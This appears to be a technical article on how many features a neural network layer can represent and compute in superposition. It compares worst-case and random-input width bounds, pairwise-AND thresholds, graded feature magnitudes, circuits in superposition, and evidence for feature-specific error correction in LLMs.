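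The one-layer theorem of Hänni and colleagues, the construction of Adler and Shavit and the bounds in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* are worst-case guarantees. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove guarantees of both kinds. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, give random-input guarantees for pairwise AND. (Search engines list that paper as *The Ball and the Box*.)

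Random-input theorems also differ in what they treat as random. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) fixes the support and draws the dictionary at random. Ivanitskiy and colleagues fix the dictionary and draw the support, and Li and colleagues draw both. In Vompa's version, nearly every dictionary works for each support, but the dictionaries that fail can differ from one support to the next, so perhaps no dictionary works for all of them. Averaging still shows that if each support fails for at most one dictionary in 10,000, then at least 99 percent of dictionaries fail on at most 1 percent of supports.

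### Interference that adds up and interference that cancels

If the dictionary consists of m random unit vectors and each feature vector serves as its own readout, a readout succeeds when its interference stays below ε. For boolean features and a threshold at 1/2, ε is 1/2.

For the worst case, assume that all the overlaps have the same sign. With k active features the interference can then reach k times the largest overlap, so every overlap has to stay below ε/k. The probability that two random unit vectors overlap by more than μ is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is at most m²exp(−dμ²/2). Setting μ = ε/k and keeping this probability below δ gives

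d ≥ (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the standard argument that *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* uses to show that width of order k² log m is enough.

A random dictionary needs the factor k² under this guarantee. Someone who knows the dictionary can pick the k features whose vectors overlap most with φ_i. Out of m random overlaps, the k largest are each about √(2 ln(m/k)/d). They are all positive, so together they raise the readout by k√(2 ln(m/k)/d), which stays below ε only if d exceeds 2k² ln(m/k)/ε².

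For a typical input, fix the support first and draw the dictionary afterwards. The k overlaps with φ_i are now independent, with random signs and a typical size of 1/√d. Their sum has a typical size of √(k/d), and it exceeds ε with probability at most 2exp(−dε²/(2k)). All m readouts must succeed, so the total failure probability is at most m times that, and

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

is enough. The factor k² has become k. Vompa proves this bound for feature values anywhere between −1 and 1, and shows that independent noise in the activations does not change the scaling if its size is at most of order 1/√(log m). Vompa also ran 40,000 trials for each of many combinations of k, m and d. The bound was conservative, and a Gaussian approximation to the interference predicted the failure rate closely once failures were rare.

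With k = 10, m = 1,000,000, ε = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, the bound for a typical input is 1,530 dimensions and the worst-case bound is 25,789.

### From one support to all of them

Most realistic requirements fall somewhere between one random support and every possible support. None of the papers cited here states a bound for linear readouts in that range, but it follows from Vompa's calculation in one further step. Let F be a family of supports, each with at most k features, fixed before anyone draws the dictionary. Each support in F fails with probability at most 2m exp(−dε²/(2k)). The probability that at least one of them fails is therefore at most |F| times as large, where |F| is the number of supports in the family. Keeping this below δ gives

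d ≥ (2k/ε²)(ln(2m/δ) + ln|F|),

which is of order k(log m + log|F|).

If F contains one support, this is the typical-input bound. If F contains every support of size k, then ln|F| is about k ln(m/k) + k, and the width grows as k² log(m/k). In between, the sufficient width for a family of m^c supports is of order (1 + c)k log m. Covering a million times as many supports therefore adds only a fixed multiple of k to the width. For the same k = 10, m = 1,000,000, ε = 1/2 and δ = 0.01:

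| Supports that must all work | ln\|F\| | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|
| one | 0 | 1,530 |
| 10 trillion | 29.9 | 3,924 |
| all 2.8 × 10^53 | 123.1 | 11,374 |

The last figure is less than half of the 25,789 from the argument about pairs. That argument requires every overlap to be below ε/k, which is stricter than necessary because no feature has its k largest overlaps all at the maximum.

The term log|F| has long appeared in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few linear measurements. *Structured Compressed Sensing* (2011) describes signal models that allow only some of the possible supports. *Universal Rate-Efficient Scalar Quantization* (2010) states that order k + log|F| measurements suffice for robust recovery. Ordinary sparsity is the case where F contains every possible support. According to a sampling theorem cited in *Analysis vs Synthesis with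 Structure* (2018), a logarithmic dependence on the number of allowed supports is unavoidable. These results allow any decoder, and they add log|F| to k. For linear readouts, the union bound multiplies k by log|F| instead, because k active features leave interference of size √(k/d) that a linear readout cannot remove.

The bound gives a sufficient width, but a better-chosen dictionary may need less. If certain features never occur together in a family, a network can let their vectors overlap and use its dimensions for the combinations that do occur. A random dictionary is drawn without using this information.

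### The price of a linear readout

The k² in the worst case could be a weakness of random dictionaries, or of using each feature vector as its own readout. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* rules out both explanations up to a logarithmic factor. For any dictionary and any linear readouts, a fixed error ε on every input with at most k active features requires

d ≥ c(k²/log k) log(m/k)

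for some c that depends on ε, provided m is large compared with k³. The proof supposes that d is smaller and finds an input that breaks a readout.

1. Write the response of each readout to each feature vector, r_i · φ_j, in an m × m matrix. The diagonal entries are close to 1. The rank is at most d, because everything passes through d dimensions.
2. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features therefore contains a pair in which one feature changes the other's readout by more than ε/k.
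3. Draw a line between every such pair. Since no group of that size is free of lines, Turán's theorem on graphs forces there to be many lines, enough that some readout suffers from at least 2k features.
4. At least k of these push the readout in the same direction. Switching on exactly those k features gives an interference above ε.

The same lower bound holds for boolean features when k is below √m, even though a boolean readout only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold, not approximate a value. It also holds for a neuron that adds a bias and applies ReLU or any other increasing function, because such a function cannot reverse the order of two readings.

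A non-linear decoder avoids the k² growth in the number of dimensions. Classical compressed sensing recovers every k-sparse list of feature values exactly from order k log(m/k) dimensions. The decoder returns the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activations. With k = 20, m = 1,000,000 and every constant set to 1, this takes about 216 dimensions, compared with about 1,445 from the lower bound for linear readouts and 5,526 from the upper bound. The smaller space contains the information about the features, but a single neuron in the next layer can't extract it.

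Several successive layers could approximate such a search, and transformers can in principle implement iterative decoders. Vompa tested iterative decoding in autoencoders trained on layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-4B, with 32 active latents. Replacing the activations with the reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.100 for an ordinary TopK encoder. The increase was 0.041 for an encoder that picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next, but 0.132 for one that refined all its estimates together for 16 rounds. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very large activations, which are best subtracted first. The gain may therefore have little to do with the gap between k and k², and Vompa leaves open how far language models use either kind of decoding.

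If storage doesn't have to be linear either, the number of dimensions is almost meaningless. Li and colleagues give a code with only 2k numbers from which a separate threshold unit can read each pairwise AND. If S is the set of active feature numbers, the code lists the coefficients of the polynomial in y formed by multiplying (y − l)² over all l in S. This polynomial is 0 at every active feature number and at least 1 at every inactive one, so features i and j are both active exactly when its values at i and j sum to less than 1/2. With a million features and five active, a coefficient can reach about 10^60, and the unit must still distinguish sums that differ by 1. No network with ordinary numerical precision could use this code. The k² log m and k log m scalings are for codes that a network can read with reasonable margins.

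### One fixed dictionary

A trained network has one dictionary and many inputs, so a theorem that draws the dictionary anew for each input does not describe it directly. The random-support theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues fits that situation better. It takes a given dictionary of unit vectors and switches each feature on independently with probability k/m. The bias of each readout removes the average interference. The remaining interference is a sum of independent terms, each no larger than the largest overlap μ. If the feature vectors are spread evenly over all directions (a "tight" dictionary), its variance is at most k/d. Bernstein's inequality, which bounds such sums, then shows that all features are correct with probability at least 1 − δ if

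k ≤ d(1/(8 ln(2m/δ)) − μ/6).

When μ is much smaller than 1/log m, this allows up to order d/log m active features on average. This is the same scaling as k log m, but it comes from averaging over inputs instead of dictionaries. It also assumes that features occur independently, which Vompa's theorem does not require.

The same paper gives an exact test for the worst case. Feature i is hardest to recognise when it is off and k other features push its reading up, or when it is on and k − 1 others pull its reading down. A threshold can separate these two cases only if the absolute values of φ_i's k largest positive overlaps and k − 1 most negative overlaps add up to less than 1. A dictionary supports k active features exactly when all its vectors meet this condition.

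This test is easy to compute, unlike the usual conditions in compressed sensing, and the k it allows depends on the geometry of the dictionary. Gaussian vectors pass, with high probability, for k up to order √(d/log m). An equiangular tight frame is a set of vectors whose overlaps are all equal in size and as small as possible. Each overlap is about 1/√d, so the test requires 2k − 1 to be less than about √d, which allows k up to about √d/2. Even with these overlaps, the worst-case limit on k is of order √d, because someone can always choose active features whose overlaps share a sign.

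### Counting errors and avoiding errors

Even for typical inputs, "correct" can mean several things when a layer has many outputs. In Li and colleagues' setting, a layer reads out the AND of every pair of features. The readout for features i and j takes the inner product of the activations with φ_i + φ_j, which is 0, 1 or 2 without interference, and outputs true if this score exceeds a threshold between 1 and 2.

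Let X be the number of wrong outputs on one draw. One can require the expected value of X to vanish, or require the probability that X = 0 to approach one. A vanishing expected count guarantees that all outputs are probably correct, but the reverse does not hold. The necessary width also depends on whether the threshold sits at the midpoint 3/2 or at its best position. When log k is much smaller than log m, the critical widths in units of k log m are these:

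| Requirement | Threshold at 3/2 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| expected number of errors vanishes | 16 | 4 |
| all outputs correct with high probability | 8 | 2 |

The 16 comes from estimating the expected number of errors. The errors that matter occur on pairs with exactly one active feature, and there are about km such pairs. Each scores 1 without interference, so it fails when interference adds 1/2. The interference on the sum of two readings has a typical size of √(2k/d) and reaches 1/2 with probability about exp(−d/(16k)). The expected number of errors is therefore about km·exp(−d/(16k)), which falls below 1 once d exceeds 16k ln(km).

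The constant is 8 because these pairs share the readings of only k active and about m inactive features, so they are not km separate chances to fail. The largest error among the active readings is about √(2 ln k) · √(k/d), and the largest among the inactive ones is about √(2 ln m) · √(k/d). If these two errors sum to less than 1/2, every pair with one active feature is correct. This requires d > 4k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m))², which approaches 8k log m when k is tiny compared with m.

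Between these two widths, the expected count comes almost entirely from rare draws. A given pair is most likely to fail when its two readings are each too high by about 1/4. On most draws, none of the k active readings is that far off. When one is, the ANDs of that feature with many inactive features fail together. The paper's title refers to the shapes that correspond to the two counts. If the pairs of errors were independent, they would fill a disc, but shared readings confine them to a rectangle inside it, which is easier to keep away from the threshold.

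Raising the threshold cuts the required width by another factor of four. Inactive features far outnumber active ones, so the largest errors occur on inactive features, where they cause false ANDs. A threshold close to 2 gives pairs with only one active feature a margin of almost 1 instead of 1/2, and the required width is inversely proportional to the square of the margin.

One simulation shows how far the two requirements can diverge. With k = 1,024, the threshold at 3/2, m = k^64 and 1.5 times the critical width for reliability, all 4,096 random draws had every output correct. By the usual rule for zero failures in n trials, this shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.07 percent. The exact expected number of errors, which Li and colleagues calculated by numerical integration, was about 2.8 × 10^19. A dictionary of k^64 features is a mathematical stress test, and the simulation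 could reach that size only because it samples the few extreme readings without building any vectors. But a milder form of the problem appears at m = k^4, about a trillion features, where 4,096 draws in one setting gave an estimated mean of 0.063 errors with a standard error of 0.011, while the true mean was 0.327. A test on random inputs can therefore miss most of the expected error and still have a small error bar.

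The average accuracy over all outputs is an even weaker criterion. It approaches 100 percent whenever d/k grows without limit, a condition that does not involve log m, because nearly all pairs have no active feature and are easy to get right. At k = 1,024, m = k^4 and the critical width for the best threshold, the network made at least one mistake on 85 percent of draws, although the expected fraction of wrong outputs was 7.1 × 10^−22. Training losses and probe accuracies are usually averages of this kind, so a good value is weak evidence that a later layer can rely on all the outputs together.

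Computing every pairwise AND correctly on every support, with the threshold at 3/2, needs width of order k² log m. So the gap between typical and worst-case inputs is the same for computing ANDs in one layer as for reading features.

### An example with 4,096 dimensions

Let d = 4,096, the width of the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B, and m = 1,000,000. Li and colleagues also give formulas that keep the log k terms. With λ₁ = √(2 ln k) and λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − k)), recovering all features on a typical input requires k(λ₁ + λ₀)² dimensions, and computing all pairwise ANDs with the best threshold requires k(3λ₁ + λ₀)².

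Recovery requires 4,026 dimensions at k = 61 active features and 4,098 at k = 62, so the limit is about 62. Pairwise AND requires 3,944 dimensions at k = 24 and 4,140 at k = 25, so its limit is about 25. The factor of 3 arises because one threshold has to separate the two lowest active readings from the highest active reading combined with the highest inactive one.

| Requirement at d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000 | Active features |
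|---|---|
| recovery, typical input | 62 |
| all ANDs correct, best threshold | 24.8 |
| expected AND errors vanish, best threshold | 23.3 |
| all ANDs correct, threshold at 3/2 | 17.5 |
| expected AND errors vanish, threshold at 3/2 | 15.5 |
| recovery, every input, Gaussian dictionary | between 2 and 215 |

Here the choice of criterion and threshold changes the number of active features by a factor of 1.6, rather than the factor of eight that the constants 16, 8, 4 and 2 suggest. Those constants apply when log k is negligible next to log m, but here ln k is about 3 and ln m about 14. Using 2k log m directly would give 148 active features for AND, six times the correct number.

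The last row combines two results from Ivanitskiy and colleagues. The first is a theorem for Gaussian dictionaries, under which a simpler quantity k′ lies between ½√(d/ln(40m²)) and (3/2)√(5d) with a probability of at least 90 percent. The lower bound is 5.7, which rounds down to 5, and the upper bound is 214.7, which rounds up to 215. The second result is that the true limit lies between half of k′, rounded down, and k′. With the same probability, the limit is therefore at least 2 and at most 215 active features.

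Their exact test narrows this range considerably. Among a million random vectors, the seven or eight that overlap most with a given vector each have an overlap of about 0.07 with it. The test adds 13 such overlaps for k = 7, giving 0.92, and 15 for k = 8, giving 1.06. A typical feature vector therefore passes at k = 7 and fails at k = 8, and the worst of the million will fail at a slightly smaller k. The union bound over all supports certifies k = 5, which is consistent with this estimate. An equiangular tight frame of this size, if one exists, would pass the test up to k = 32.

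The random-support theorem gives a weaker guarantee at this size than its scaling suggests. With δ = 0.01, the term 1/(8 ln(2m/δ)) is 0.0065. The largest overlap among a million random vectors is about 0.11, so μ/6 is 0.018, and the formula gives a negative number. Even with the smallest possible overlaps, the guarantee covers only 16 active features on average. The order d/log m describes how the limit grows in wide layers and can't be used to estimate the limit for this layer.

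All of these figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the formulas for typical inputs mark the middle of a gradual transition. Refining the formulas by using exact normal quantiles instead of λ₁ and λ₀ raises the limits from 62 to about 83 for recovery and from 25 to about 37 for AND. At the refined limit for AND, however, all outputs are correct on only about 15 percent of inputs in the large-k theory. For 99 percent success with m = k^4, the required width is 2.2 times larger at k = 64 and 1.54 times larger at k = 1,024.

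The count k also has to include every feature active in the layer. Li and colleagues show that activity a set of readouts does not use still interferes with them. If only a quarter of the active features belong to the set whose ANDs the layer computes, the limit on active features in that set falls from about 25 to about 8, with 24 other features active at the same time.

### Which guarantee fits real inputs

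Some features occur together in text far more often than others, so text is not a uniform draw of k features. For random dictionaries, these correlations leave the scaling of random-input guarantees at k log m. Vompa's bound holds for each support separately, so it also holds on average over any distribution of supports, as long as the dictionary was drawn independently of them. The thresholds of Li and colleagues have the same property, because every support of size k has the same chance of failure under a Gaussian dictionary.

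Ordinary text is also far from adversarial. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains at most 10 trillion different supports at a given layer. By the union bound, a layer that must read all of them correctly needs about 2.6 times the width that a single support needs at a 1 percent failure rate. At d = 4,096, the layer can then handle only 10 active features instead of 26. Covering all conceivable supports would reduce the number to 5, but nearly all of those supports would never occur.

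Each layer's failure rate δ also has to be small, because failures can add up across layers. If each of 32 layers fails on at most 1 percent of inputs, up to 32 percent of inputs could fail in at least one layer. But reducing δ from 1 percent to one in a billion multiplies the required width by only 1.8, because δ appears inside a logarithm.

A random-input guarantee gives no protection when someone chooses inputs using knowledge of the dictionary, as in a deliberate attack. It also assumes that the feature vectors are independent of which features occur together, and training breaks this independence because the network learns its vectors from the same text that determines those combinations. Training may separate the vectors of features that often need to be told apart, which would let the network hold more features than a random dictionary could. It may also give similar directions to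 features that usually occur together, and then the interference from an unusual combination can all point the same way. Neither scaling then applies automatically. Anyone with an estimate of the learned dictionary can still run the exact test of Ivanitskiy and colleagues on it, or restrict the sum of overlaps to combinations of features that occur in real text.

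## On or off features and features with magnitudes

The limits of about 62 active features for recovery and 25 for pairwise ANDs, at a width of 4,096, hold only if every active feature has the value 1. In a trained network, active features may have different values. A feature for positive sentiment could have a larger value for an ecstatic review than for a lukewarm one, and later layers could use the difference.

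Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate magnitudes with colours. Red, green and blue are the three features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and they lie along the three vectors at 120 degrees from the earlier example. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3), because equal amounts of all three cancel. If at most two of the three are active, each point in the plane corresponds to only one set of values, so the values can be recovered. But a simple readout can still lose some of them. With red at 1 and green at 0.3, the readings for red, green and blue are 0.85, −0.2 and −0.65, and a ReLU sets both green and blue to zero. With blue at 0, green's reading is positive only when green is more than half as strong as red.

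### Binary, graded and noisy features

A binary feature is either on or off, while a graded feature has a magnitude that later layers use. A noisy readout of a binary feature also varies, but the variation comes from other features, and the network would perform best by ignoring it.

These cases are hard to tell apart in a histogram of readings. With 60 active features in 4,096 dimensions, interference has a typical size of √(60/4096), or about 0.12, so readings of a strictly binary feature would mostly fall between 0.76 and 1.24 when the feature is on. Normalisation adds more spread. Transformer layers rescale the activations to a roughly fixed length before reading them, and the sum of k nearly orthogonal unit vectors has a length of about √k. If the number of active features rises from 20 to 80, each feature's reading therefore halves, even though the feature itself has not changed.

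A property can also be binary while the network's representation of it is graded. A text is either in French or not, but after one ambiguous word the network might represent "in French" with a value of 0.6 because the language is still uncertain. This matters for the capacity theorems only if later layers respond differently to 0.6 and to 1.

### Where the proofs rely on 0 and 1

Boolean features are either 0 or 1, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of 1/2. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* shows that if k features are active, no two feature vectors overlap by more than μ, and other noise adds at most ν to any reading, thresholding recovers every feature whenever kμ + ν is below 1/2.

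Readouts that subtract a bias also rely on features being binary. In their random-support theorem, Ivanitskiy and colleagues subtract about 1/2 from each reading, apply a ReLU and double the result. Without interference, this maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, but it maps 0.7 to 0.4 and everything below 0.5 to 0. A readout that sets small readings to 0 and leaves larger ones unchanged, as a JumpReLU autoencoder does, avoids distorting the larger values but still loses the small ones.

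Logic gates have a similar problem. On binary inputs, ReLU(x + y − 1), the product xy and the smaller of x and y all equal the AND. On graded inputs they are different functions:

| x | y | ReLU(x + y − 1) | product | minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The neuron in the universal AND construction computes max(0, x + y − 1), which is never larger than the product xy. If x and y are both present and independently uniform between 0 and 1, the neuron outputs 0 half the time. Changing the bias does not fix this, because two features at 0.5 have the same sum as one feature at 1 with the other absent.

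When such gates are stacked, the shortfall from 1 can double at every level, because a gate whose inputs are both at least a is only guaranteed to output at least 2a − 1. Inputs of 0.9 can produce outputs of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 at successive levels.

Deep boolean constructions prevent this by pushing values back towards 0 and 1 between computing layers. For a single feature, two neurons are enough. The function

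g(u) = 2ReLU(u − 1/4) − 2ReLU(u − 3/4)

is 0 up to u = 1/4 and 1 from u = 3/4 onwards, so it removes any error of up to 1/4. It also erases sizes. A graded value of 0.6 becomes 0.7, then 0.9, then 1 over three layers, while 0.4 becomes 0.3, then 0.1, then 0.

No other function of the reading can do better. If 0.6 and 0.7 are both allowed values, a reading of 0.7 could be a correct 0.7 or a 0.6 with an error of 0.1, and any function that returns the right value in one case returns the wrong value in the other. Error correction needs either gaps between the allowed values or several independent readings of the same value to average. The error-correction layer of Hänni and colleagues relies on the gap between 0 and 1 to take a boolean vector with interference of about 1/√d and return the same vector with less interference.

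### What small values cost

Suppose that active features take values between a and 1, where a is above 0. A threshold at a/2 leaves a margin of a/2 on either side. Write z for the value of an active feature and E[z²] for the average of its square. With a random dictionary, the interference on one reading has a typical size of √(kE[z²]/d), and it exceeds the margin with probability at most about 2exp(−da²/(8kE[z²])). All m readouts are then correct with probability at least 1 − δ if

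d ≥ 8k · (E[z²]/a²) · ln(2m/δ).

Magnitudes multiply the required width by E[z²]/a², the average squared size divided by the smallest squared size. For binary values this ratio is 1, which gives the earlier bound for typical inputs. Doubling every magnitude doesn't change the required width, because the interference and the margin grow by the same factor.

For values spread uniformly between a and 1, E[z²] is (1 − a³)/(3(1 − a)). With m = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01:

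| Active values | E[z²]/a² | Width for 10 active features | Active features at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 1 | 1,530 | 26 |
| uniform on [0.5, 1] | 2.3 | 3,568 | 11 |
| uniform on [0.2, 1] | 10.3 | 15,801 | 2 |
| uniform on [0.1, 1] | 37 | 56,577 | none |

The smallest entries in the last column are rough, because with only two or three active features the sum of squares can be well above its average. A guarantee that holds for all values between a and 1 has to allow for a weak feature among strong ones, so its factor is 1/a², or 25 for a = 0.2.

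Guarantees for every input change in the same way. If active values can be as low as a, the overlaps in Ivanitskiy and colleagues' exact test must sum to less than a instead of 1. At d = 4,096 and a = 0.2, an equiangular tight frame of a million vectors, if one exists, would support 6 active features instead of 32. A typical vector in a random dictionary passes the test with 1 active feature instead of 7.

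*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* similarly distinguishes two criteria for a linear readout. The readout's average squared error depends on the feature values only through their second moments, as in the numerator of the cost factor. Whether it can separate present from absent features on every input depends only on the smallest active value. A few weak features can therefore break a worst-case guarantee while barely affecting the average error.

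Features with several distinct levels lie between binary and continuous ones. Suppose a feature takes the values 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with the seven nonzero levels equally common. Compared with a binary feature, the margin falls from 1/2 to 1/14, and the width needed to recover every level exactly rises by a factor of 20. A network could instead represent the level as a three-digit binary number, with one binary feature per digit. The average number of active features would then rise by a factor of 1.7, and the width by a factor of about 1.8. A linear readout could still recover the level by adding the digits with weights 4, 2 and 1. Binary features therefore need less width wherever a network has to pass on exact levels, although extracting the digits from a graded signal takes extra neurons.

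### Values close to zero

As a approaches 0, the factor grows without limit. In the geometric terms of *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, the activations for a feature that is barely on converge to those for the same feature switched off, so no linear readout can separate the two cases with a fixed margin, for any dictionary and any number of active features.

Approximate recovery can still work well. With ten active features whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, and again a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the interference on a reading is typically 0.029. To keep the expected number of false alarms at 0.01 per input, the threshold has to be about 5.6 times that, or 0.16. Roughly 16 percent of active features fall below the threshold, so the readout finds all ten on only about 17 percent of inputs. But the missed features are small and together account for only 0.4 percent of the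 total squared size, so the layer does well on squared error even though it is overloaded by the standard of exact recovery.

Recovering the sizes themselves to within ε takes

d ≥ (2kE[z²]/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

dimensions for a typical input. With ten active features, values uniform between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 12,700, or eight times the width for binary features. The worst-case bounds in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* already allow for magnitudes. Magnitudes therefore leave the growth in k and m unchanged at a fixed tolerance. They force the tolerance down, and the width rises as 1/ε².

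### Thresholding and the number of computed features

Whether a network can threshold its values also affects how much it can compute over many layers. The deep network of Hänni and colleagues carries every value forward as an approximate linear reading, and at fixed k it handles about d^(3/2) features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* derives that figure from two error sizes, leaving out powers of log d:

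1. A computing layer leaves errors of about 1/√d in the readings.
2. The correction layer can repair incoming errors only if they are below about d^(1/4)/√m.
3. The two layers fit together if 1/√d is at most d^(1/4)/√m, which means that m is at most d^(3/2).

At d = 4,096 the computing layer leaves errors of about 0.016. The correction layer tolerates errors up to 8/√m, which falls to the same value at m = 262,144. Better linear readouts would not reduce these errors much. If each readout returns exactly 1 for its own feature, its average squared overlap with the other features is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), which is close to 1/d when m is much larger than d.

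Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after every stage, so that the next stage starts from exact 0s and 1s. Errors then only have to stay below the margin, and capacity rises to at least order d²/log²d, with an upper limit of order d²/log d. The advantage may appear only in very wide networks. With base-2 logarithms and all constants set to 1, d²/log²d is about 117,000 at d = 4,096, fewer than the 262,144 above for d^(3/2), and it overtakes d^(3/2) only beyond d = 65,536. This comparison favors the d^(3/2) construction because it omits that construction's own logarithmic factors.

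The d^(3/2) limit applies to one way of alternating computation and correction, and *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* does not claim that it applies to every network that avoids thresholds. It is not a capacity for graded features either, because the correction layer in that construction also needs boolean values. If later layers use the features' magnitudes, neither proof applies, and one might expect errors to accumulate until deep computation in superposition becomes impossible.

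### Small networks that compute with continuous values

*Circuits in Superposition*, a 2024 post by Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel, offers a way around this. It replaces logic gates with small neural networks that can compute anything, including functions of continuous values, and packs T of them into one large network. At most k of them receive a nonzero input at a time. Bushnaq and Mendel conclude that if each small network has n parameters, the large network needs about kTn, up to logarithmic factors. So the number of small networks that fit grows with the number of weights in the large network, not just its number of neurons.

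The construction assigns several large neurons to every small neuron and averages over them to read the small neuron's value. Each large neuron is also used by many other small networks and gives a wrong value when one of those is active. As long as few networks are active, most of the large neurons assigned to a small neuron give the right value. But the post's calculation for several layers contained an error, and with its original wiring the noise grows too much from layer to layer.

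The sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2* by Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), fixes this with different wiring. Corresponding neurons in any two small networks share at most one neuron of the large network, which caps the interference between them. The construction also reshuffles the assignment of neurons at every layer, so the same pairs do not keep interfering with each other.

The most damaging noise leaks from active circuits into inactive ones, then returns to the active circuits in the next layer. All T circuits have their weights in the large network whether they are active or not, so each can pass noise on. If a small network has w neurons per layer and the large one has d, the noise grows by a factor of about √(Tw/d) per layer without any suppression. If the small networks together have ten times as many neurons as the large one, the noise grows by a factor of 3.2 per layer, or about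 32,000 over nine layers.

The sequel suppresses this with the flat part of the ReLU. It assumes that all values in an inactive circuit are 0 and that a small disturbance does not switch its neurons on. Noise can then pass only through neurons that an active circuit is using. In inactive circuits it stays at about √(kw/d) in every layer. In active circuits, from layer 2 onwards, it is about

(w/d) · √((l − 1)kT) at layer l,

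so it grows with the square root of depth instead of exponentially. Keeping even the worst errors below the signal limits the number of circuits to about

T = d²/(k²w²), up to logarithms.

With d = 4,096 and T = 10,240 circuits, each 4 neurons wide, the circuits together have ten times as many neurons as the large network. If 5 circuits are active and constants are set to 1, the noise in the active circuits is 0.22 at layer 2, 0.44 at layer 5 and 0.66 at layer 10, relative to a signal of size 1. Nothing removes this noise, because the values inside an active circuit may be continuous, which leaves no gap in which to place a threshold.

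For fixed k and w, the number of circuits grows as d², about as fast as in the fully thresholded construction, so near-quadratic capacity does not require every value to be boolean. The network has to clean up the values that should be exactly 0, but it can leave the rest graded. The binary assumption is therefore easier to accept as a description of whether a circuit is in use than of the values it computes.

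The bound is optimistic at moderate widths. *Rotations in Superposition*, a later post, tests the framework with hand-set weights, using circuits that rotate two-dimensional inputs. A comment on the post gives the working range as T(w/d)² below 0.004. Circuits share neurons only if Tw exceeds d, so under this condition the large network must be more than 250 times as wide as a circuit for any superposition to occur. At d = 4,096 and w = 4, the condition allows about 4,200 circuits, four times as many as would fit if each had its own neurons. The formula d²/(k²w²) gives about 42,000 for k = 5.

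*Circuits in Superposition 2* also predicts that each circuit in a trained network should use only a small share of the neurons, because a neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through. Linsefors found early signs of this in one-layer toy models, where circuits connected sparsely to neurons only after Linsefors added noise to the inputs to imitate the conditions in a later layer. These preliminary experiments suggest that one-layer toy models are a poor guide to how deep networks handle noise from earlier layers, since they never face it. The calculation also assumes that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. If circuits do similar things, their errors can add up in the same direction.

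### Activation plateaus

If a network corrects errors, small changes to its activations should have little effect on its output. In 2023, Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus in GPT-2 small, which are regions around an activation vector where the output hardly changed. Hänni and colleagues regarded this as weak evidence for error correction. Other mechanisms could also produce a plateau. For example, when a layer divides its input by that input's length, a small disturbance to a long vector almost disappears, whatever the disturbance's direction.

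Error correction in superposition should treat some directions differently from others, because it acts on each feature separately. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* by constructing candidate feature directions from pairs of contrasting prompts, then perturbing the residual stream along one such direction or a mixture of two. The models tolerated small perturbations in both cases, but were less robust along the pure directions than along the mixtures.

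Thresholds would have this effect. A perturbation along one feature direction puts its whole length into one reading, where it may cross the threshold. A mixture of the same length divides it between two readings, and both may stay below. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the pattern with a power p. If a perturbation has components c₁ and c₂ along two features, they model its effect as a function of

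(|c₁|^p + |c₂|^p)^(1/p).

When p = 2 and the directions are perpendicular, the p-norm is the ordinary length, and no direction is special. At p = 4, an even mixture of two directions with length 1 has a p-norm of only 0.84. In a toy model with known features, the method recovered p above 2 for the true feature directions, and p fell towards 2 as the directions rotated away from them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret p above 2 as consistent with feature-specific error correction.

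This is better evidence than a plateau alone, because it rules out explanations that treat all directions alike. It does not establish that features are binary. A network that filters out weak signals from absent features, but passes on the size of features that are present, would also be more sensitive along feature directions. *Circuits in Superposition 2* describes such a network. One could tell the two apart by comparing the effect of adding a small amount of an absent feature with the effect of changing the size of a present one. A boolean network should respond to neither change, while a network with graded features should respond only to the second.

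### How large the values are in practice

The linear predictability of autoencoder errors that Engels and colleagues measured could come from missing binary features or missing graded ones, since both would produce nearly the same pattern. For rare, independent features with perfect readouts, a linear function explains a share E[z³]²/(E[z²]E[z⁴]) of the variance in the sum of the squared feature values, where z is a feature's value. This share is 100 percent for binary values, 94 percent for values uniform between 0 and 1, and 75 percent for exponentially distributed values. The measured range of 70 to 95 percent in most layers is compatible with all three once other sources of error are included.

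A more direct test would replace every active latent of an autoencoder with its average active value and measure how much worse the reconstruction and the model's predictions become. If latents rarely overlap, the replacement loses a share 1 − E[z]²/E[z²] of the reconstruction's squared size, where z is a latent's value when active. This share is 0 for binary values, 13 percent for values uniform on [0.2, 1], 25 percent for values uniform on [0, 1], and 50 percent for exponential ones. The effect on predictions would be more informative than the reconstruction error, because the model may not use variation in size that the autoencoder reproduces.

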